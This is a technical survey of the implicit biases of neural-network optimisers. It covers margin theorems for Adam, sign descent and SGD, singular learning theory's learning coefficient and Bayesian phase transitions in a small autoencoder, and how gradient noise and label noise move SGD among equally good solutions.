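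Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to distinguish even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Signum and Adam reached the largest maximum-norm margins, and Muon reached the largest margin under its own norm. The ordering was the same for ReLU networks, which their theorem doesn't cover.

The condition on the learning rate matters. *Watch Your Step* studies very small steps with a learning rate proportional to t^α. If α is greater than 1/L − 1/2, no single norm describes the margin that Adam maximises on deep linear networks with L layers. With three layers, a constant learning rate (α = 0) meets this condition. For a linear classifier (L = 1), the learning rate would have to grow faster than √t to meet it.

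The cause is Adam's running average of squared gradients, which keeps at least a fraction β₂ of its value at each step. In a deep network, the output changes faster as the weights grow, so the gradients can shrink faster than this average does. Adam's denominators then preserve the relative sizes of the early gradients, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate learning-rate multiplier for each weight. Because the early gradients depend on the starting weights, different starting weights can lead to different directions on the same data. The loss eventually falls at a rate set by β₂. With β₂ = 0.999, it halves about every 1,400 steps, largely regardless of the learning-rate schedule.

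Experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images agreed with this account. The networks were trained with ε = 0 until the loss reached 10⁻²⁰. The maximum-norm margin was largest when the learning rate was proportional to t^(−0.7), and it was small and decreasing when the learning rate was constant.

### The boundaries that SGD and Adam learn

We can know which weight norm a network favours without knowing what boundary it draws between inputs. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the boundary directly, using inputs drawn from three Gaussian clusters. In one setting, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the two positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The first coordinate alone separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster.

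The networks have a single hidden layer of ReLU units, no biases and fixed output weights of +1 or −1. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that gradient descent turns every unit's weight vector towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the steps are very small and the loss is linear, −y f(x), averaged over the whole distribution. The network then predicts the sign of x₁, so its decision boundary is a vertical line.

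The proof is for Adam with β₁ = β₂ = 0, which is sign descent. A unit with a positive output weight gets steps of equal size in both coordinates, even where the gradient in the second is smaller, so it ends up along (1, 1) or (1, −1). For a unit with a negative output weight, the steps in the second coordinate alternate in sign and cancel, so it ends up along (−1, 0). In a very wide network, the sum of these units has the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|, which gives a bent boundary. For example, the point (−0.05, 0.3), which is closer to a positive cluster than to the negative one, is negative under the straight boundary and positive under the bent one.

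Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the bent boundary has a lower test error for a range of cluster shapes and separations. They analysed Adam with β₁ and β₂ close to 1 only when each cluster shrinks to a point. In that case, the difference from gradient descent is smaller.

With 5,000 training examples, 1,000 hidden units and the logistic loss, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's at a similar training loss. Moving the clusters closer together widened the gap to about 0.6 points. These gaps are small because the vertical line already classifies most points correctly.

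The gaps were much larger when a feature that predicted the training labels became unreliable in the test. In one task, training images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner and those of 1 and 2 had a green one, and the test images had the colours swapped. In the Dominoes task, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck. The photograph always matched the label, while the digit had a 95% correlation with it. In a third task, each input had 50 bits. The label was the sign of an eight-bit staircase, and one other bit was strongly correlated with the label.

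| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with swapped colour patches, accuracy | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after refitting the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean staircase, accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Boolean staircase, correlation with the true rule after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |

On the coloured digits, a linear model agreed with 95.5% of the SGD network's predictions and 84% of the Adam network's, so SGD had learned a rule closer to linear. On Dominoes, the Adam network's accuracy of 14% on a two-class problem means that it, too, usually followed the digit when the digit and the photograph disagreed. The improvement after refitting suggests that Adam's hidden layers contained more information about the photograph, even though the original output layer made little use of it.

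Adam also did better on the worst-performing groups in four standard benchmarks: Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds), CelebA (hair colour correlated with gender), MultiNLI (sentence pairs in which negation words suggest a contradiction) and CivilComments (toxicity correlated with mentions of demographic groups). Its average accuracy across groups was also slightly higher. Vasudeva and colleagues note that SGD may do better when the simple feature remains reliable, since a preference for that feature can then improve accuracy on new data of the same kind.

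### How much of the limit a training run reaches

The margin theorems describe what happens after the network has fitted its training data, and some of their effects appear only at losses that ordinary training doesn't reach. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a pair of MNIST digits with Adam's default ε of 10⁻⁸. Just after training accuracy reached 100%, Adam behaved like sign descent and increased the maximum-norm margin. It shifted towards the Euclidean margin only after the loss fell below 10⁻⁷, by which time training and test accuracy had long stopped changing.

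*Watch Your Step* reports a similar delay in three-layer networks. Runs with ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸ had similar margins for most of training. Even near the end, at losses around 10⁻¹⁰, the schedules that had produced larger maximum-norm margins still did. The theorem for ε = 0 is therefore the better guide for runs without weight decay, even though ε is never zero in practice.

A larger margin may also do little for test accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues generated labels with a small sparse network and trained wider networks to reproduce them. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, suits this task because it favours sparse weights. It produced more networks with good test accuracy than gradient descent did, but those networks didn't always have larger margins. When they trained with gradient descent until training accuracy was perfect and then switched to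 coordinate descent, test accuracy improved only marginally, so the choice of optimiser mattered mainly before the networks had fitted the data. Vasudeva and colleagues' proofs use a linear loss, so the difference they establish between gradient descent and Adam also doesn't depend on vanishing gradients or on the slow approach to a maximum margin.

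## Singular learning theory tested on a small autoencoder

The margin theorems describe how the weights change during training. Singular learning theory instead uses the volume of weight space where the weights fit almost as well as the best ones to derive which regions the posterior favours and how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data.

### Volume near a solution

Take the loss to be minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, and let L(w) be its average over the data distribution. Around a solution with loss L₀, the excess loss is K(w) = L(w) − L₀. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the nearby weights whose excess loss is below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

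V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and the whole number m is the multiplicity. The λ in this formula has nothing to do with the kernel eigenvalues that shared the letter earlier. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ bits to narrow the weights down to those with half the excess loss.

In a regular model, different weights give different functions, and the loss near its minimum is a quadratic bowl. With d weights, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose radii grow as √ε. Its volume therefore grows as ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2. If the loss is constant along some directions and quadratic along the others, λ is half the number of quadratic directions. At more degenerate points, counting directions no longer gives λ, and finding it exactly requires algebraic geometry.

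The posterior weight of a region after n examples, before normalisation, is the integral of e^(−nL(w)) times the prior density. Taking out e^(−nL₀) leaves the integral of e^(−nK(w)). That factor is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the integral is roughly V(1/n). Minus its logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL₀ + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

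This sketch uses the average loss, but Watanabe proved the formula for random samples, where the training loss at the best weights replaces L₀.

The test loss follows from the same formula. The probability that a Bayesian learner gives to the next example is the integral for n + 1 examples divided by the integral for n. Its loss on that example is therefore the increase in free energy. The term λ log n increases by about λ/n, so the expected test loss is about L₀ + λ/n. This applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, and a single weight setting drawn from it does worse on average.

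Watanabe's theorems require K to be analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. ReLU units break this requirement because they have a kink. The theorems also require a positive prior density at the best weights and a large n. The simplest versions assume a realisable target, one that some weight setting reproduces exactly. Other versions instead limit how much the difference in loss between weight settings varies across examples.

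### Two weights that multiply

The model w₁w₂x has two weights, and its slope is their product. Suppose the true function is zero, the prior is uniform on the square [−1, 1]², and the inputs are scaled so that K = w₁²w₂². The model fits perfectly wherever w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0, and these points form a cross.

For tolerance ε, the near-optimal weights satisfy |w₁w₂| < δ, with δ = √ε. In the positive quadrant, every w₂ is allowed when w₁ < δ, and w₂ can go up to δ/w₁ otherwise. Integrating over w₁ gives the near-optimal share of the quadrant as δ + δ log(1/δ) = √ε (1 − ½ log ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. For a regular model with K = w₁² + w₂², the near-optimal region is a disc covering πε/4 of the square, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

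| Tolerance ε | Share of weights within it, w₁w₂x | Share of weights within it, regular model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 33% | 0.79% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6% | 0.0079% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.79% | 0.000079% |

The test error of a Bayesian learner is therefore about 0.5/n in the first model and 1/n in the second. The extra weight in w₁w₂x adds almost nothing to the test error. If the true slope were 1 instead of 0, the perfect fits would form the smooth curve w₁w₂ = 1, and λ would again be ½, but m would be 1.

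The discussion under *My impression of singular learning theory* uses this model to examine what the theory adds to simply counting the weights that compute each function. One answer there is that the theory favours the crossing point (0, 0) over other perfect fits such as (0, 1), which is true in the limit of infinite data. The effect is very weak, however, because λ is ½ everywhere on the cross and only the multiplicity is higher at the centre. With a million examples, about 42% of the posterior has both weights within 0.1 of zero, and reaching 90% takes about 10³⁹ examples.

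The preference also does not affect predictions, because every point on the cross computes the zero function. The same is true of any realisable target. All weights with zero excess loss give the same outputs on inputs like those in the data, so λ can affect the error on such inputs only while the posterior still includes weights that fit imperfectly.

### A simple region against a complex one

The free energy can compare regions with different losses. Suppose a simple region has an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 2, and a complex one has an excess loss of 0 and λ = 5. Without the constant and multiplicity terms, their free energies are 0.01n + 2 log n and 5 log n.

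| Examples | Free energy, simple region | Free energy, complex region | Posterior share of complex region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.8 | 34.5 | 0.002% |
| 2,000 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 6% |
| 2,330 | 38.8 | 38.8 | about 50% |
| 3,000 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 99.7% |

The posterior moves almost entirely from one region to the other around n = 2,330, although the regions themselves do not change there. This shift is called a Bayesian phase transition. Where it happens also depends on the constants, so if the prior gave the simple region an advantage of 3 in free energy, the transition would come near n = 2,670.

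The posterior also switches to the complex region later than would be best for prediction. A Bayesian learner confined to the simple region has an expected excess test loss of 0.01 + 2/n, against 5/n for one confined to the complex region, so the complex region predicts better above n = 300. The switch comes later because the free energy sums the prediction losses from the first example onward, and the complex region's lower losses after n = 300 must first offset its higher losses before that point.

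### Coefficients for low-rank regression

For the two-layer linear network W₂W₁x, Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe calculated λ exactly. If both matrices are d × d and the true matrix has rank r, their result reduces to

λ = (3d − r)(d + r)/8

when 3d + r is even. When it is odd, λ is 1/8 higher and m = 2. With d = 1 and r = 0 this gives ½ and 2, the values for w₁w₂x.

With d = 20, the autoencoder has 800 weights. If the true matrix is zero, the product W₂W₁ must be zero. Setting W₂ to zero achieves this but imposes 400 conditions on the weights. Giving W₂ rank ten and confining the columns of W₁ to the ten dimensions that W₂ maps to zero imposes only 300 conditions, 100 on W₂ and 200 on W₁. Half this number gives λ = 150.

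λ is 159.5 for a true matrix of rank two and 200 for one of full rank, so the Bayesian learner's test error is only 20% lower for the rank-two matrix. A network with two hidden units would have λ = 38 on the rank-two target, half the target's 76 degrees of freedom. Degeneracy alone therefore gives the wide network a fairly weak preference for low rank, and small starting weights can give gradient descent a much stronger one.

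Exact values of the local learning coefficient are rare for nonlinear networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound for many analytic activation functions. The bound matches known values for networks with a single scalar input, but for the 20 × 20 linear network it is 200 regardless of the rank.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

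When researchers can't calculate λ, they estimate it by sampling weights around the solution w\*. If nearby weights have probability proportional to e^(−tK(w)), their average excess loss K is about λ/t for large t. For example, with one weight and K = w², the average is 1/(2t) and λ = ½. The estimate is therefore t times the average excess loss, usually with t = n/log n.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the sample. As Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, describes it, each step is

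w ← w − ηt∇L(w) − η(w − w\*)/h² + √(2η) ξ

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, η is the step size and h is the distance the sampler can easily move from w\*. The estimate subtracts the loss at w\* from the average loss of the sampled weights.

This baseline is wrong when w\* isn't a local minimum, as is common partway through training. The sampler then finds weights with a lower loss than w\*, and the estimate can be negative. For a linear loss with gradient g, Cai calculates an expected estimate of −t²h²‖g‖², which depends on the chosen h and does not measure degeneracy.

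Another estimator, which Cai credits to Imai (2019), multiplies the variance of the loss by t² and needs no baseline. But measuring the loss on random batches adds batch noise to the variance. In five runs of a small network on MNIST, the uncorrected estimate fell between epochs 40 and 100, while the estimate corrected for batch noise rose. At epoch 40, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value.

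Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate of λ can be wrong at practical values of t. For w₁w₂x with the uniform prior, t times the exact average excess loss is 0.41 at t = 10,000, below λ = 1/2, because of the multiplicity. Researchers also use estimates of λ to follow stages of training in transformers, but there are no exact values to check those estimates against.

### The autoencoder and its polygons

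An autoencoder is a network that has to reproduce its input. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied one small enough for some coefficients to be calculated exactly. It compresses six numbers into two and outputs

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b is a list of six biases. Each example has one non-zero input, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The network originally comes from a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues.

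The six columns of W are arrows in a plane, one per input. If only input i is on, with value μ, output j is ReLU(μWᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). A perfect network would give each arrow length 1 and keep every pair at least 90 degrees apart, but only four arrows fit in a plane that way. With a fifth arrow, some neighbours are at most 72 degrees apart, and negative biases have to suppress the unwanted outputs. In the best pentagon, the biases are −0.28 and a neighbour's output stays at zero until μ exceeds about 0.67.

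Chen and colleagues proved that several such regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

| Arrangement | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | no exact value |
| Square, one positive bias | 0.1042 | no exact value |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Each coefficient λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss changes. The network has 18 weights and biases, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the hexagon has λ = 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which frees three more directions and lowers λ to 7. If the sixth bias is positive, it must equal 1/12 and the sixth arrow must have length zero, so those three directions are no longer free. The table gives no exact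 value for the squares because the loss isn't analytic there.

### Transitions in the posterior

Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.02055 and raises λ by 1.5. Chen and colleagues used a standard Gaussian prior, which gives the hexagon a lower density because its weights are larger, and this adds 2.75 to its free energy. The two regions are then equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

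which gives n = 601. To test this, they sampled the posterior for ten random datasets at each sample size, using a general-purpose Monte Carlo method. They classified the samples by the number of corners of the polygon and the number of positive biases. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

This is a success for a formula that holds only in the limit of large samples. But the prediction depends on the constant 2.75, without which the equation gives n = 445 instead of 601. The theorem doesn't determine all of the constant, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the prior density supplies most of it.

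The loss is also scaled inconsistently. Chen and colleagues' stated likelihood multiplies the squared error by ½, but the losses in the equation don't include this factor. Including it would move the prediction to about 1,320, so the match holds only if the sampled posterior left the factor out as well. Below 400 examples the classification became uncertain, and they advise against giving much weight to agreement in that range.

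### Transitions in SGD

Chen and colleagues then trained the autoencoder by SGD on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20. Some runs started close to a square so that they would pass through high-loss critical points. Another 400 runs started from weights sampled from the posterior at n = 100. The loss plateaued at the values of the known critical points and dropped quickly between them, and the estimated λ rose at each drop.

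Only a minority of the 30 runs that started near the square made any such transition. The estimated λ was negative for the most degenerate critical points at the standard SGLD settings, though Chen and colleagues report that the estimates still ranked the points correctly.

The same critical points dominate the posterior, but the transitions between them don't match as well. The last value in the table below comes from putting the critical points' losses, coefficients and prior terms into the same equation.

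| Transition | Sample size at which the posterior's preference changes | SGD on 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one positive bias to pentagon | about 380, by the formula | observed |
| Pentagon to hexagon | 601 by the formula, 600–700 by sampling | not observed |
| Pentagon to pentagon with one positive bias | about 1,590, by the formula | observed |

At 1,000 examples, the posterior favours the hexagon, which SGD didn't reach from the pentagon. By the formula, the plain pentagon also still has about 30 times the posterior probability of the pentagon with a positive bias, yet SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the one with the bias. That move lowers the loss but raises the λ log n term, which affects the posterior and not gradient descent.

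Chen and colleagues say that transitions in training and in the posterior need not be related, since high-loss barriers can separate regions that the posterior moves between. They propose a weaker link, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", in which each transition in training has a counterpart in the posterior at some sample size. They found likely counterparts for all the observed transitions except two, for which the calculation was inconclusive. But SGD transitions lower the loss, so if the constants are ignored, a counterpart exists whenever λ rises. The hypothesis also doesn't require the sample size to be close to the size of the training set.

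Loss also falls as complexity rises in saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which can be explained without a Bayesian posterior. The autoencoder results are therefore good evidence that degenerate critical points shape both Bayesian learning and SGD training, but much weaker evidence that free energy determines where SGD goes.

### Which functions have low coefficients

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalise. Its theorems predict a preference for regions with low λ, but they don't establish which functions have low λ or why those functions should suit real data. Skalse doesn't object to treating training as Bayesian, and considers SGD close enough to sampling for this purpose.

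His example is a learner for polynomials of degree four with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The learner could fit the single data point (1, 1) with the constant 1, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ because so many weights can vary without changing it. The volume calculation doesn't support this. On a single data point, every perfect fit has λ = ½. If the inputs vary and each function in turn is taken as the true one, each of the five coefficients contributes ½, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, which slightly favours the constant.

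In a different example, the function that most people would call more complex has the lower learning coefficient λ. The one-weight model (1 + θ³)x⁴ computes x⁴ at θ = 0 and the zero function at θ = −1. If x⁴ is the true function, the excess loss near θ = 0 is proportional to θ⁶, so λ = 1/6. If the zero function is the true one, the loss near θ = −1 is quadratic, so λ = 1/2.

Daniel Murfet, one of Chen's co-authors, agreed in reply that such models exist. In his account, λ measures how much it takes to refine nearly correct weights within a given model, which differs from the length of the shortest program for a function. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, if its assumptions hold in practice, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on real data.

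Some presentations make a broader claim. The summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, for example, describes the theory as using degeneracy to explain why networks generalise. Murfet accepted that some expository writing had misled readers on this. He sees the theory's value mainly in understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training.

Skalse also wrote that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the parameter-function map. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the map, the prior and the true distribution, and that a test error of λ/n describes generalisation. Both points are correct, but they do not answer most of the criticism. The formula holds for any analytic model, good or bad, so someone still has to show that λ is low for real networks on real data. For a single draw from the posterior,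 the expected test loss is about L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where ν measures how much the fit varies across the posterior. Murfet similarly describes the remaining problem as explaining why L₀, λ and ν are all small.

Skalse's other main objection is about the large-sample limit, where classical theory already guarantees good generalisation for many models. In the replies to Skalse's post, Murfet answers that only experiments can show how large the sample has to be, and cites the autoencoder as an encouraging case. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* expresses more doubt about large networks, because errors in the approximation can grow exponentially with the number of weights.

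According to the same critique, the guarantee requires exact singularities. Adding 10⁻⁴(w₁² + w₂²) to the excess loss w₁²w₂² changes λ from ½ to 1. With 100 examples, the added term hardly affects the posterior, which behaves as if λ were still ½. The exact value describes the posterior well only well beyond 10⁸ examples. An estimate of λ at a realistic scale can therefore be more useful than the true coefficient, although the theorems are about the true coefficient.

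One reply to Skalse connects low λ to simple functions. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the spare unit can vary without changing the function, which lowers λ. The low-rank coefficients follow the same pattern, with λ rising from 150 to 200 as the true rank rises from 0 to 20. Skalse responded that this still depends on the assumption that small networks describe the real world well, which the mathematics of the posterior can't establish.

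## Gradient noise among equally good solutions

In the autoencoder experiments, SGD moved between regions that the posterior also visits, but not in the posterior's order. That comparison did not cover what happens after the network fits its data, when the gradient of the full loss is zero and so cannot favour one perfect fit over another. SGD, however, computes its gradient on random batches, and the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient acts as noise that could keep the weights moving. If this noise moved the weights towards degenerate solutions, SGD would end up resembling a Bayesian learner.

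The easiest noise to analyse is Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction, which is called isotropic. Gradient descent with very small steps and isotropic noise is Langevin dynamics:

dw = −β∇L(w) dt + √2 dB

Here B is Brownian motion, and β is the strength of the gradient relative to the noise. If the weights stay in a bounded region, their distribution eventually becomes proportional to e^(−βL), which is the posterior for a flat prior with β in place of the number of examples. The long-run agreement therefore follows from the choice of noise. It's less obvious how a path that starts at one perfect fit reaches a more degenerate one.

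### A pull along the valley

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, works out a family of two-weight examples that includes L = w₁⁴w₂², which is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, the loss is quadratic in w₂ near the w₁-axis, so λ = ½, and grows as the fourth power of w₁ near the w₂-axis, so λ = ¼. The posterior favours the w₂-axis because λ is smaller there.

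Suppose β is large and the path starts on the w₁-axis at w₁ = 1. The noise pushes w₂ away from zero and the gradient pushes it back, much faster than w₁ changes. For a given w₁, w₂ therefore settles into a Gaussian with variance 1/(2βw₁⁴), which makes the average of βL equal to ½. The slope of the loss along w₁ is 4w₁³w₂², or 4L/w₁, so the average drift of w₁ is

−4 × ½ / w₁ = −2/w₁

This is a pull towards the origin that grows without limit as w₁ shrinks. The loss is flat along the axis, but the noise keeps the weights slightly off it, on the walls of a valley that widens towards the origin. On these walls, the downhill direction points partly towards the origin.

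The drift lowers w₁² at a rate of 4 and the noise raises it at a rate of 2, so w₁² falls by 2 per unit of time on average, and a path from w₁ = 1 takes half a unit of time on average to reach the origin. On the w₂-axis, the same calculation gives a drift of only −1/(2w₂), and w₂² grows by 1 per unit of time on average. The path can pass through the origin there, but it doesn't stay. In the limit of large β, it also doesn't return to the w₁-axis, because the valley around the w₂-axis is much wider. With β = 10,000, at a distance of 1 from the origin, the weights typically stray 0.07 from the w₂-axis but only 0.007 from the w₁-axis.

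For the symmetric loss w₁²w₂², Larsson finds that the path stops at the crossing point in the limit of infinite β. The crossing point differs from the other minima only in its higher multiplicity. This limit is a poor guide to finite β, because the posterior favours the crossing point so weakly that a path at any realistic β would leave it again.

### The general result

Larsson extends the argument to any non-negative analytic loss by dividing its perfect fits into parts, each with a single λ and multiplicity. Each part has its own limiting random motion, and a path can leave the part only by entering a more degenerate one or by leaving the region under study. This suggests that the path moves through increasingly degenerate parts and, without leaving the perfect fits, ends in the most degenerate one it can reach, which need not have the lowest λ overall.

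The proof shows only that the process's Dirichlet form, a quantity that characterises the process, converges on each part separately. Larsson leaves open whether the process itself converges and whether the separate motions join into one. The proof requires the loss to be analytic, as Watanabe's theorems do, and it also requires the noise to be isotropic.

This λ also differs from the one in Watanabe's theorems. Larsson's λ describes the loss on a fixed training set, but the formula for test error uses the λ of the average loss over the data distribution. Perfect fits to the training set can compute different functions, so a drift among them can change predictions. Moreover, if the kernel matrix H on the n training inputs is invertible at a perfect fit, the squared training loss is quadratic in exactly n directions there, so every such fit has the same λ, n/2. The ordering by λ only separates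 fits at which H is singular, and in very wide networks H usually isn't.

Among tied fits, the amount of curvature matters. In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) studied perfect fits that form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions everywhere. They derived how SGD moves along this surface, for any noise covariance, in the limit where the step size η goes to zero and the number of steps grows as 1/η². With isotropic noise, the motion includes a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures (the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). The posterior also puts more probability where this sum is lower, because lower curvature means that more of the nearby weights are nearly optimal. On the w₁-axis in the example, the only non-zero curvature is 2w₁⁴, which produces the pull of −2/w₁.

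### Label noise

The noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others. With the squared loss, it vanishes at a perfect fit because the error on every example is zero, so the weights stop changing. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that ordinary mini-batch SGD that starts at a perfect fit stays there, even if that solution is poor.

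Theorists therefore often study SGD with label noise, in which the algorithm adds a fresh random number to the label at every step. The noise then persists at a perfect fit, and its covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so it is strong in steep directions and absent in flat ones. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that a perfect fit attracts this process only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

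(1/n) Σⱼ ‖∇f(xⱼ; w)‖²

This is the average of the NTK's diagonal entries K(xⱼ, xⱼ). At a perfect fit, it equals the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all the curvatures) up to a constant factor. A minimum is "flat" in this sense if small changes in the weights barely change the outputs on the training inputs. In a linear model or a lazy network, the kernel and therefore this average stay fixed, so label noise doesn't favor one solution over another. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no effect in ReLU networks with a single trainable layer.

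They did see one in networks with two trainable layers. They fitted two-layer ReLU networks to twelve points on a line. Without label noise, the fitted curves depended heavily on the starting weights. With label noise, training first fitted the points and then, over a much longer period, straightened the curve between them. In one comparison, the curve's length was 5.2 without label noise and 4.3 with it. They also tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank five from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. Training error reached zero with or without label noise, but test error fell to zero only with it. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) reports a similar contrast in deeper factorisations.

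Li, Wang and Arora applied their theory to the model of Woodworth and colleagues, where each weight is uᵢ² − vᵢ². If the target depends on only κ of the d inputs, SGD with label noise and small enough steps learns it from about κ log d random examples, starting from almost any weights. Gradient descent needs small starting weights to learn it from as few examples. Label noise therefore takes the model out of the lazy regime.

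But noisy gradient descent doesn't always find the same solution as gradient descent from small starting weights. In the regression w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the kernel entry is proportional to u₁² + v₁² + 4(u₂² + v₂²), because the second input is twice as large. For given w₁ and w₂, the smallest value of this sum is |w₁| + 4|w₂|, which is 10 at (0, 2.5), 9 at (1, 2) and 5 at (5, 0).

| Training of the factorised model | Final weights | Output at (1, 0) |
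|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from large factors | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent from small factors | (0, 2.5) | 0 |
| SGD with label noise | (5, 0) | 5 |

Small initial factors favour the larger input because its weight grows faster. Label noise penalises that input because errors in its weight change the output more. This conflict doesn't arise in Li, Wang and Arora's theorem, where the inputs have equal size on average.

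Damian and colleagues allowed larger steps and proved that SGD with label noise, started near a perfect fit, comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty. The penalty is ησ²/B times a sum over directions of curvature, where σ is the size of the label noise and B is the batch size. A direction with curvature h contributes −log(1 − ηh/2)/(2η) to the sum. When ηh is small, this term is approximately h/4, so the penalty again favors a small trace. The term grows without limit as h approaches 2/η. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 19 adds 58 times as much to the penalty as a curvature of 1.

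Label noise and the posterior both favour low curvature, but they can rank solutions differently. For example, one perfect fit might have curvatures 10 and 0.01, and another might have curvatures 1 and 1. The posterior and isotropic noise favour the first because the product of its curvatures is smaller (0.1 against 1), but label noise favours the second because the sum of its curvatures is smaller (2 against 10.01).

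### Where SGD gets stuck

The two-weight example shows a bigger difference. The model w₁²w₂ with a correct answer of zero has the loss ½w₁⁴w₂², half of the one above. Under label noise of size 1, w₁ drifts at −w₁³, with time measured in units of 1/η² steps. This pull weakens towards the origin, whereas the pull from isotropic noise grew. With η = 0.01, moving from w₁ = 1 to 0.5 takes 15,000 steps, and moving from 0.5 to 0.25 takes another 60,000. The path never reaches the w₂-axis. If it starts on the w₂-axis, it doesn't move, because the output gradient is zero there, which makes the noise zero too.

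*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations with this behaviour. The models are polynomials in one or two weights, multiplied by a Gaussian input, and the data have noisy labels. In one experiment, the perfect fits form a line with a more degenerate point on it, and the loss is quadratic across the line. SGD zigzags across the line and drifts towards the degenerate point, as the posterior would suggest, but slows down sharply near it. In another experiment, the loss across the line is flatter than quadratic. Runs that start on this line keep a constant distance from the most degenerate point, although no barrier separates them from it and the posterior concentrates on that point as the sample grows.

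A barrier between two minima adds a further complication. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculated how long Langevin dynamics takes to leave a set of perfect fits by crossing a barrier of height b. With d weights and temperature T = 1/β, the mean time is proportional to

T^(λ − d/2) e^(b/T)

when the multiplicity is 1. At T = 0.01, lowering λ by ½ makes the stay ten times as long, other things equal, while raising the barrier by 0.05 makes it about 150 times as long. Degenerate solutions are therefore harder to leave, but barriers can easily outweigh λ. The formula assumes isotropic noise, an analytic loss, a periodic weight space and a single route over an ordinary saddle.

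In the one-weight simulations of *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, SGD with a large enough learning rate always escaped from a sharp, non-degenerate minimum to a degenerate one. The sharpness of the starting minimum mattered more than the height of the barrier, because the noise is stronger where the loss is steeper. When both minima were degenerate, no run escaped from the less degenerate one, though the posterior eventually concentrates on the other. These models are tiny, and in a network with millions of weights a path may nearly always have some steep direction available. But they show that SGD doesn't sample the posterior in general.

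### The tempered posterior

A weaker claim is that SGD samples a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power as if the dataset were larger or smaller. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the standard argument, which assumes small steps and small batches and replaces the noise covariance with the identity matrix. SGD then becomes Langevin dynamics, but replacing the covariance this way is not valid at degenerate solutions.

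Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, propose a different mechanism for ordinary SGD. Late in training, the distance the weights have moved grows as t^a with a below ½, which is slower than Brownian motion. They model this as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the low-loss regions. The local learning coefficient λ acts as the dimension of the pores, and the spectral dimension s measures how much of the pore space the path reaches. The model gives a = s/(2λ).

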